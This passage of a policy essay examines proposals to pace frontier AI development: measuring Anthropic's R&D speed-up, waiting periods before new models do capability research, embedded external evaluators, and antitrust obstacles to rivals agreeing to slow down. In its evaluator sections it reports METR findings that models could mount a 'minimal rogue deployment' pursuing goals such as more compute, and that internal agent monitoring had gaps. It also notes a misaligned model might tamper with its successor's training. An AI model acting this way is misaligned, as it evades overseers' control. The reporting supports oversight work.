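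Wording can matter a lot near a threshold. In the public version of its August risk report, Anthropic described a significant speed-up from AI, but one of less than a factor of two. Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, points out that the private version was less definite. Its central estimate was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but considered a true figure above two plausible. METR, which had read the private version, calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more.

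METR's own measurements were no more precise. METR used an index of model capability to estimate that Anthropic's scores had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95% confidence interval from 1.5 to 2.8. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) adds that other reasonable analyses gave anything from 1.1 to 2.9, and that the figure fell to 1.4 when METR included other developers' models. If a standard took effect once the pace of progress had doubled, neither a company nor a regulator could use this evidence to prove whether the company had reached that threshold. Whoever had the burden of proof would lose, so the standard would have to assign that burden and fix the method of measurement before anyone knew the result.

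### Fourteen days or ninety

Amodei treats recursive self-improvement (RSI) as a spectrum. At one end, AI companies have for years used models for mundane jobs such as writing code to filter data. Full RSI, with no human involved, is at the other end. He thinks it would be dangerous for any company to go that far, and proposes a waiting period to draw a line somewhere between the two. Under the law he outlined in November 2026, a developer with a significantly more capable frontier model could not use it to improve future frontier models for perhaps 60 to 90 days. A qualified agency could later make the wait much longer.

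Anthropic is trying a shorter version on itself. For 14 days after it trains a model that advances the frontier, the company will not use that model for research meant to make future models more capable. Parekh notes that safety and security staff can use the model during this time, and that Amodei calls the company's voluntary steps experiments rather than permanent commitments. As of 2 December, the newest Responsible Scaling Policy that Anthropic listed was from July, so the wait is not yet part of the company's main safety policy.

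The rule also leaves people and older models free to continue capability research. Anthropic decides for itself whether a model advances the frontier. A law would need a better test, since a developer could otherwise split one large advance into several small ones. The companies may be moving towards a common measure. Parekh reports that Amodei credited OpenAI for a new metric based on perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text.

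Olle Häggström, who writes about the risks of AI, was nearly speechless at how short the wait is. In an earlier post he had compared AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon, with Amodei proposing to slow down to 50. After reading the new essay, Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, decided that he should have said 85. He supposes that RSI needs six more generations of Claude before Anthropic can no longer stop it. If nothing at all moves forward during each wait, the rule gains

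6 × 14 = 84 days

or less than three months. He regards both assumptions as generous to Anthropic, since six generations may be far too many and some progress would surely continue during the waits.

Under the same assumptions, the wait that Amodei wants in law would gain between 360 and 540 days, roughly the year or two he hopes for. Häggström objects that Amodei will not adopt the longer wait without a guarantee that OpenAI and other competitors will do the same. Häggström argues that anyone on course to destroy the world should take every chance to delay it, whatever others do, and he wants Anthropic to stop.

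Amodei has not answered Häggström directly. His closest statement to a reply appeared two days before the criticism, in The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026). He argues there that even a short delay keeps a new model from immediately starting work on its successor, and says that Anthropic may lengthen the delay.

He has a point that a wait would matter more in a fast take-off. Today, a two-week wait is short compared with the months a company spends on each generation. But if AI did the same work in days, the wait would take up most of the cycle. This table extends Häggström's arithmetic to show how long six generations would take, in months of 30 days.

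| Work needed per generation | No wait | 14 days | 60 days | 90 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 months | 24 | 27 | 36 | 42 |
| 1 month | 6 | 9 | 18 | 24 |
| 5 days | 1 | 4 | 13 | 19 |

A 14-day wait hardly changes the top row, but it makes the fastest take-off almost four times as long. It also limits a company that needs each new model to build the next to 26 generations a year, however quickly AI works. A wait of 60 to 90 days lowers that limit to between four and six. Four months is still very little time to react to six generations of AI, so Häggström's complaint about the length still applies.

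The ceiling would be higher in practice than on paper, because the previous model keeps working during the wait. Suppose the new model could build its successor in a month and the old one works half as fast. The old model would finish the job alone during a 60-day wait, so the generation would take two months instead of the three in the table. The wait achieves less when the two models are closer in speed.

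### Models that outsiders don't know about

A waiting period starts on the day a company finishes training a model, and outsiders usually don't know when that is. They can see when the model is released publicly, but by then it may have been doing research inside the company for months. Every rule in the first table has this problem, because RSI does not require a company to release anything. In Fudenberg and Koh's theory, too, the longer a company can hide a model, the harder it is for rivals to hold back together.

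For years, evaluators mostly tested the final version of a model shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. A misaligned model inside a company might also interfere with the training of its successor before any outsider had tested it. Apollo adds that much of the risk depends on how the company behaves, such as whether it monitors all of its AI agents and what it does when one acts strangely. Testing the model alone does not measure this. Apollo has an interest in this conclusion because it hopes to work inside the companies itself, but the incident supports its argument.

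METR's Frontier Risk Report (May 2026) tried a different approach. OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic cooperated with a study of what newly trained models could get away with inside the companies before anybody outside knew they existed. 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report* calls it the first systematic study of this kind. METR concluded that at all four companies, AI models had the means, motive and opportunity to start a "minimal rogue deployment", in which AI agents pursue goals of their own, such as getting more computing power. METR's *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (October 2026) describes another outside test, which found gaps in how OpenAI monitored its own agents. OpenAI has since extended its monitoring.

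For a pact between developers, the most useful thing about the Frontier Risk Report is that four rivals let the same outsiders examine the same question. A company that knows only about its own weakness may fix it quietly and assume that its competitors are worse. Here each company could learn that the others had a similar problem. *Pacing the Frontier* later tried to create the same kind of common knowledge about people's fears. The Frontier Risk Report did not test whether any of the four was keeping to an agreed speed, because no such speed existed.

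### Examiners in the building

Amodei's September plan would make this sort of access permanent, modelled on the government supervisors who work inside banks. He called this "the key step for verifiability of any pacing commitments". *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) quotes this passage to attack it.

In October, Anthropic gave six METR employees company equipment, a workspace and access to internal tools, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Boero (2026) stresses in *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* that Anthropic cannot veto METR's published conclusions, though it can require some redactions. Anthropic is also working with SecureBio and the consultancy Accenture, which have less access than METR. In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic says that evaluators need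 expertise and independence, and should not own shares in the company they examine.

In November, OpenAI announced a similar arrangement in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire each work there within an agreed scope. They publish independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

Even a limited right to redact can remove much of the evidence from an outside assessment. To study acceleration at Anthropic, METR had the equivalent of about two and a half full-time people at the company from August to October. They interviewed around 15 employees and looked at internal data, but did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or its unreleased models. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic left the main conclusions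 alone but redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose that these redactions had been made, and it published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers speed up. This is awkward because, as Axios reported, the company had promised in May to publish more detail about how AI was accelerating its work. But the concern is serious. If METR had explained exactly how Anthropic doubled its pace, rivals might have copied its methods, and the attempt to monitor a take-off would have sped up the take-off.

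A review published in October shows how redactions grow with access. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* under older terms that let Anthropic veto the entire review. Anthropic removed nothing, but the three METR researchers had based their review only on the internal version of one report, so they had less confidential information to reveal.

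Gyges thinks METR is too small and too close to Anthropic to be a meaningful check, and that Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. METR discloses that some of its staff have strong social ties to people at AI companies, and that it works out of a research centre that also hosts some of those people. An accountant with similar ties might well have to withdraw from an audit. METR took no payment for the acceleration study, only free use of Anthropic's models, which it mostly used to analyse data. It can afford this because, according to its own announcement, it raised commitments of about $71 million in the six months to August 2026. Karpf's question about who pays the evaluators therefore applies to METR's donors.

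The field's shortage of evaluators also creates a security problem. METR now holds confidential information about several competing companies, which makes it an attractive target. It had two security incidents in 2026. In one, attackers stole a key that gave access to public models, but METR believes they obtained no sensitive information.

### What checking can replace

An embedded evaluator can observe what a company does. At Anthropic, one could compare the date a training run ended with records of the jobs the new model did in the next two weeks. Evaluators can also check whether an incident happened, whether anyone reported it, and whether the safety team received the computing power it was promised. OpenAI promised its superintelligence team 20% of its computing power and broke that promise, which would have been hard to hide from someone with access to the accounts.

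Ideas are much harder to track. A researcher might use the new model for safety work, as the 14-day rule allows, notice a trick that makes training more efficient, and try it with an older model the next morning. No record would show a breach, and the researcher might not think of it as one. Evaluators also can't see intentions. A company that postpones a training run to improve safety looks much like one that is waiting for chips, and in neither case can others be sure what the company will do next time.

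Evaluators cannot see projects at companies that have not given them access. Conitzer lists four start-ups working on RSI, one of which, Recursive, advertises "safe, self-improving superintelligence". None of the four signed the White House Accord. Chinese developers are also outside these arrangements, and checking on them would require the kind of monitoring between states that Plan A describes.

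A rival that reads a redacted report no longer needs to believe Anthropic's account of its own conduct, but it still has to trust that METR is competent, that Anthropic showed METR everything relevant, and that the missing evidence supports the verdict. Irene Solaiman, the head of policy at Hugging Face, argues that evaluators need expertise and repeatable tests as well as access. With repeatable tests, a second evaluator could run the same test at another company, and rivals could compare the results without seeing each other's secrets.

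How much must still be taken on trust depends on the rule. An evaluator can publish a short answer to "Did the new model do capability research before day 60?" without revealing how the model works. Answering "Has the risk become too high?" takes an argument, which readers cannot judge if most of the evidence is removed. The waiting period is therefore a better basis for a pact between rivals than a risk threshold, even though it measures something less important. Evaluators would still have to judge which research counts as capability research, and most disputes would probably be about that.

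If Anthropic sent METR away, as Gyges rightly says it could, its rivals would notice and have good reason to suspect that it was about to speed up. If every frontier company had evaluators on site, a company that wanted to race in secret would first have to deceive them or remove them publicly. That would not stop a company determined to win, but it would give the others some warning, and they could keep holding back until that warning came.

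## Does competition law allow rivals to slow down together?

If the frontier companies drafted an agreement to wait 60 days before using a new model in research, and to let the same evaluators check that they did, their lawyers might tell them not to sign it. Competition law is meant to stop rivals from agreeing to give customers less than they would get under competition, and a slower pace would make customers wait longer for better models.

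Section 1 of the Sherman Act of 1890, the main American competition statute, prohibits every contract, combination or conspiracy "in restraint of trade". Courts judge most agreements between competitors under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits. But they treat a few kinds of agreement, such as price fixing, as illegal per se, whatever the justification. Agreements to limit output usually fall into this category. Felstead, who wants safety cooperation to be easier, points out in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* (2026) that a joint pause would look like an agreement to limit output, since rivals would be promising one another to hold back new products.

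Article 101 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union prohibits agreements that restrict competition, including those that limit "technical development". A pact to slow AI research fits that description fairly well. An agreement is exempt if it improves products or promotes technical or economic progress, gives consumers a fair share of the benefit, restricts competition no more than necessary, and leaves substantial competition in place.

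Until 2004, companies could ask the European Commission for this exemption in advance. Since then, the Commission has offered competitors who set standards together just one informal safe harbour, for sustainability, according to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*. Companies now have to judge for themselves whether they meet the conditions, and risk fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover if they get it wrong.

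Two cases suggest how the European Commission might view an agreement to slow down. In a decision published in 2000, it let nearly all of Europe's washing machine makers agree to stop selling their least energy-efficient models. In 2021 it fined BMW and Volkswagen €875 million because they and Daimler had agreed not to compete on cleaning diesel exhaust better than the law required, although the three had not fixed prices. AI companies could claim a public benefit, as the washing machine makers did, but they would be delaying their best products rather than withdrawing their worst.

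### Why "it was for safety" is a weak defence

The leading American case is *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978). The society's code of ethics barred its members from bidding against one another on price. The society argued that price competition would lead to cheap, careless engineering and endanger the public. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

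The Court did not deny that competition can sometimes produce dangerous work, but it held that Congress had already chosen competition and that judges could not reopen that choice for one industry. It added that an exception for dangerous goods and services would amount to repealing the Act. The case for a pact between AI developers rests on the same claim as the engineers' argument, that competition makes the product dangerous.

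AI companies have a better argument than the engineers had. A client who wanted a safe bridge could pay for a better engineer, but the worst harm from AI would fall on people who never bought it. Felstead thinks this difference might make a court more sympathetic to a monitored pause that begins only when a model fails a test. An antitrust expert quoted in the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026) warns that if safety can excuse a loss of competition, other industries will ask courts to weigh whatever social aim is popular at the time.

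A company has a stronger legal case if it can argue that a safety measure makes competition work better. For example, customers can't easily tell which model is safe, and a common test would let them compare. This argument supports a testing standard much better than it supports a promise to delay a release.

### From shared research to shared limits

Lawyers were sorting forms of cooperation by risk well before the present dispute. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020) concluded that joint work between AI laboratories can be lawful, and even good for consumers, if the laboratories have the right procedures for keeping it within antitrust law. Shin-Shin Hua and Haydn Belfield's *AI and Antitrust* (2021) considered proposals ranging from redirecting research to reviewing one another's systems. No American court has ruled on a safety agreement between AI developers, so the ratings below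 rest on general principles and could be wrong.

| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | Why |
|---|---|---|
| Sharing safety research | Low | Nobody gives up a product, though the talks must not drift into release plans |
| Sharing incident reports | Low | Reports about past failures help everyone avoid them, if they leave out prices and customers |
| Common testing standards | Low to moderate | Tests help customers compare models, but costly ones can keep newcomers out |
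| Joint evaluators | Moderate | Each company can decide alone how to respond to its results, but an evaluator could carry secrets between rivals |
| Agreed release dates | High | Customers wait because rivals have agreed not to compete on speed |
| Agreed limits on research | High | Rivals stop competing to invent better products, even if they release nothing late |

Cooperation carries more legal risk the more it would slow a take-off. Companies can exchange incident reports without slowing down, but an agreed limit on research could hold back the work that makes AI improve itself.

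Small changes in design can move a scheme from one row to another. Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett have proposed that developers pause in response to test results, which Felstead describes as follows:

1. Evaluators test frontier models for dangerous capabilities.
2. If a model fails, its developer pauses work on it.
3. The other developers learn of the failure and pause work on similar models.
4. Researchers investigate the danger and reduce it.
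5. Work resumes once the models meet agreed safety thresholds.

If each company decides for itself whether to pause, there is no agreement, so the legal risk is low. If they all sign a contract to pause, a court might find it illegal per se. A middle option is for each company to sign a separate contract with the same auditor, who runs the tests and triggers the pauses. Felstead considers this more defensible, but one company's failed test would still keep another company's product off the market.

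To trust a pact, developers need firm commitments, prompt notice of failures, inspections and penalties for cheating. Felstead observes that these features would also prove in court that an agreement existed and what its terms were. Developers could make the agreement harder to prove by keeping it vague, but they would then find it much harder to rely on.

### Amodei's waiver and the consumers' lawsuit

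In his September essay, Amodei called some useful forms of coordination "legally challenging" and asked for a narrow waiver for safety talks between competitors. Constantin reports that governments would only have to permit the talks, not take part in them. According to ABC News, Altman replied that OpenAI could work on safety without a waiver.

Both can be right because they were talking about different things. A company can improve its own monitoring or let in evaluators without anyone's permission, and it can share most safety research without much worry. Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, also thinks the companies have more room for joint safety work than one would expect from the argument over a waiver. Amodei's request has force when it applies to a joint limit on the pace of research.

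On 18 September, six days after Amodei's essay, four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI (the new name of Musk's AI company) in a federal court in California. They say the companies illegally agreed to slow the improvement of competing products. *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026) reports that the complaint contains no leaked documents and does not allege that the safety concerns are fake. The plaintiffs rely on public statements and press reports, and treat Amodei's essay as an offer and his rivals' replies as acceptance. They cite his request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the legal risk, and the companies' decision to go ahead without one as evidence of intent.

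This approach has some precedent in *Interstate Circuit v. United States* (1939), in which a cinema chain sent film distributors a letter that named all of them as recipients and asked each to impose the same restrictions. The Supreme Court held that distributors who went along with the plan, knowing it needed everyone's cooperation, had joined a conspiracy even if they never spoke to one another. But those distributors had changed their terms, whereas the AI companies had endorsed slowing down without settling by how much. In November, Musk was still predicting that his next model would overtake Anthropic's. The lawsuit had produced no reported ruling by early December.

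The consumers want triple damages and an injunction. They claim that a slowdown reduces the value of their subscriptions, according to the Associated Press' *Lawsuit claims Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google violated antitrust laws* (2026). If, hypothetically, 50 million subscribers each paid $20 a month and lost a tenth of the value for a year, their losses would total $1.2 billion and the tripled award would be $3.6 billion. Companies competing for trillions could survive that, but an injunction would end a pact to slow down.

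The consumers do not object to the companies asking the government for regulation, and American law generally protects competitors who do so together. *Pacing the Frontier* asked for government action, so it is legally much safer than an agreement between the signatories' employers would be. But chief executives' public statements to one another can become evidence, even though they help build the common knowledge that cooperation needs.

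It is hard to know how much safety work antitrust law has already prevented. When OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models in 2025, they used only released ones. The International Center for Law & Economics cites a suggestion that antitrust concerns may keep companies from sharing unreleased systems. The two companies would also have wanted to protect their trade secrets, so an antitrust waiver might not have changed much.

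### What Washington has done

As of early December 2026, Congress had passed no exemption that would let AI companies agree to slow down. The closest bill is the U.S. Senate's *Collaboration on Adversarial Threats and Security Risks Act* (2026), which members introduced in both chambers on 23 July. It would create an antitrust exemption for companies that share information about the risks of frontier models. Its definitions cover the theft of model weights, the planting of backdoors, and automated questioning meant to copy a model's abilities. Just Security's *Antitrust Uncertainty and AI Security Collaboration* argues for a targeted law of this kind because such copying helps Chinese developers stay close behind while American companies fail to work together against it. The bill might therefore lengthen the American lead, but sharing information about these threats is very different from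 agreeing to slow development.

In December 2024, the Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which both enforce antitrust law, withdrew their guidelines from 2000 on collaboration between competitors. In February 2026 the two agencies asked the public what should replace them, but no final guidelines had appeared by early December. The Competitive Enterprise Institute (2026), a free-market think tank, asked for clear safe harbours for joint work on AI safety and cybersecurity. The Mercatus Center wanted more certainty for four kinds of AI collaboration, including safety testing and standards, but none of the four is an agreement to slow down.

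Officials have shown little sympathy for anything broader. In April, Omeed Assefi, then the acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, warned AI companies about sharing information and collaborating, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026). FTC chair Andrew Ferguson said in September that "everyone should be deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an exemption, since the regulations could protect them from challengers. Godoy (2026), in *FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*, notes that Ferguson was giving a personal opinion. By October the administration was calling the companies' request "moat-digging", and Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'* describes the exemption they sought as broad, whereas Amodei had spoken of a narrow one.

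### Ways to make a slowdown lawful

Congress could pass a statutory exemption. Felstead, writing in Lawfare in March, suggested modelling it on the existing one for sharing cybersecurity information. Most of the antitrust experts polled by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, opposed an exemption, and one said industries had long used safety to justify anticompetitive standards. In 1969, for example, the Justice Department accused the big American carmakers of using a joint programme on pollution controls to delay installing them. The carmakers settled without admitting it. A law that exempts "safety cooperation" without defining it precisely would invite companies to use it as cover for anticompetitive agreements. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the companies' request for an exemption "a ruse".

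Many of the Chamber's experts preferred guidance or advance review. Companies can describe a plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, which states whether the department intends to challenge the plan. During the Covid-19 pandemic, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests within seven days. A letter is easier to withdraw than a statute is to repeal, but it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs such as the four consumers. It would also cover only what the companies had described, and rivals who met to discuss test results could still start talking about prices. Publishing the letter, giving it an expiry date and keeping minutes of every meeting would make such talks harder to hide.

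If the government sets the standard, the legal problem can almost disappear. Felstead notes that a company is plainly not conspiring with its competitors when it obeys a law that requires it to stop at a certain level of capability. An official's approval protects companies much less than a law does. In *United States v. Socony-Vacuum Oil* (1940), the Supreme Court said that oil companies would have gained no immunity even if officials had known about their scheme and tacitly approved it. Companies therefore also need to be careful in the meetings promised in the White House Accord.

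Companies can also gain control of an official-looking standard. In the 1980s, makers of steel conduit, the piping that protects electrical wires, recruited new members for a fire-safety association and paid for them to attend its annual meeting. The recruits helped defeat a proposal to allow plastic conduit by 394 votes to 390. A jury found that the makers had restrained trade, and in *Allied Tube v. Indian Head* (1988) the Supreme Court refused them antitrust immunity. A board setting AI tests would need members who do not depend on the leading developers.

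Competition law allows a company to slow down on its own, and a rival that sees this can independently decide to do the same. Anthropic's postponed training run is lawful on this basis, and so would be an independent decision by OpenAI to postpone one. However, companies could use public announcements to negotiate without meeting. The FTC can act against an invitation to collude even if nobody accepts it, so a public promise to slow down if named rivals do the same carries more legal risk than slowing down alone. Yet in a stag hunt, a worried company would most want to make that conditional promise. The legally safest course is to slow down first and ask for nothing in return, which puts the company at a disadvantage if nobody follows.
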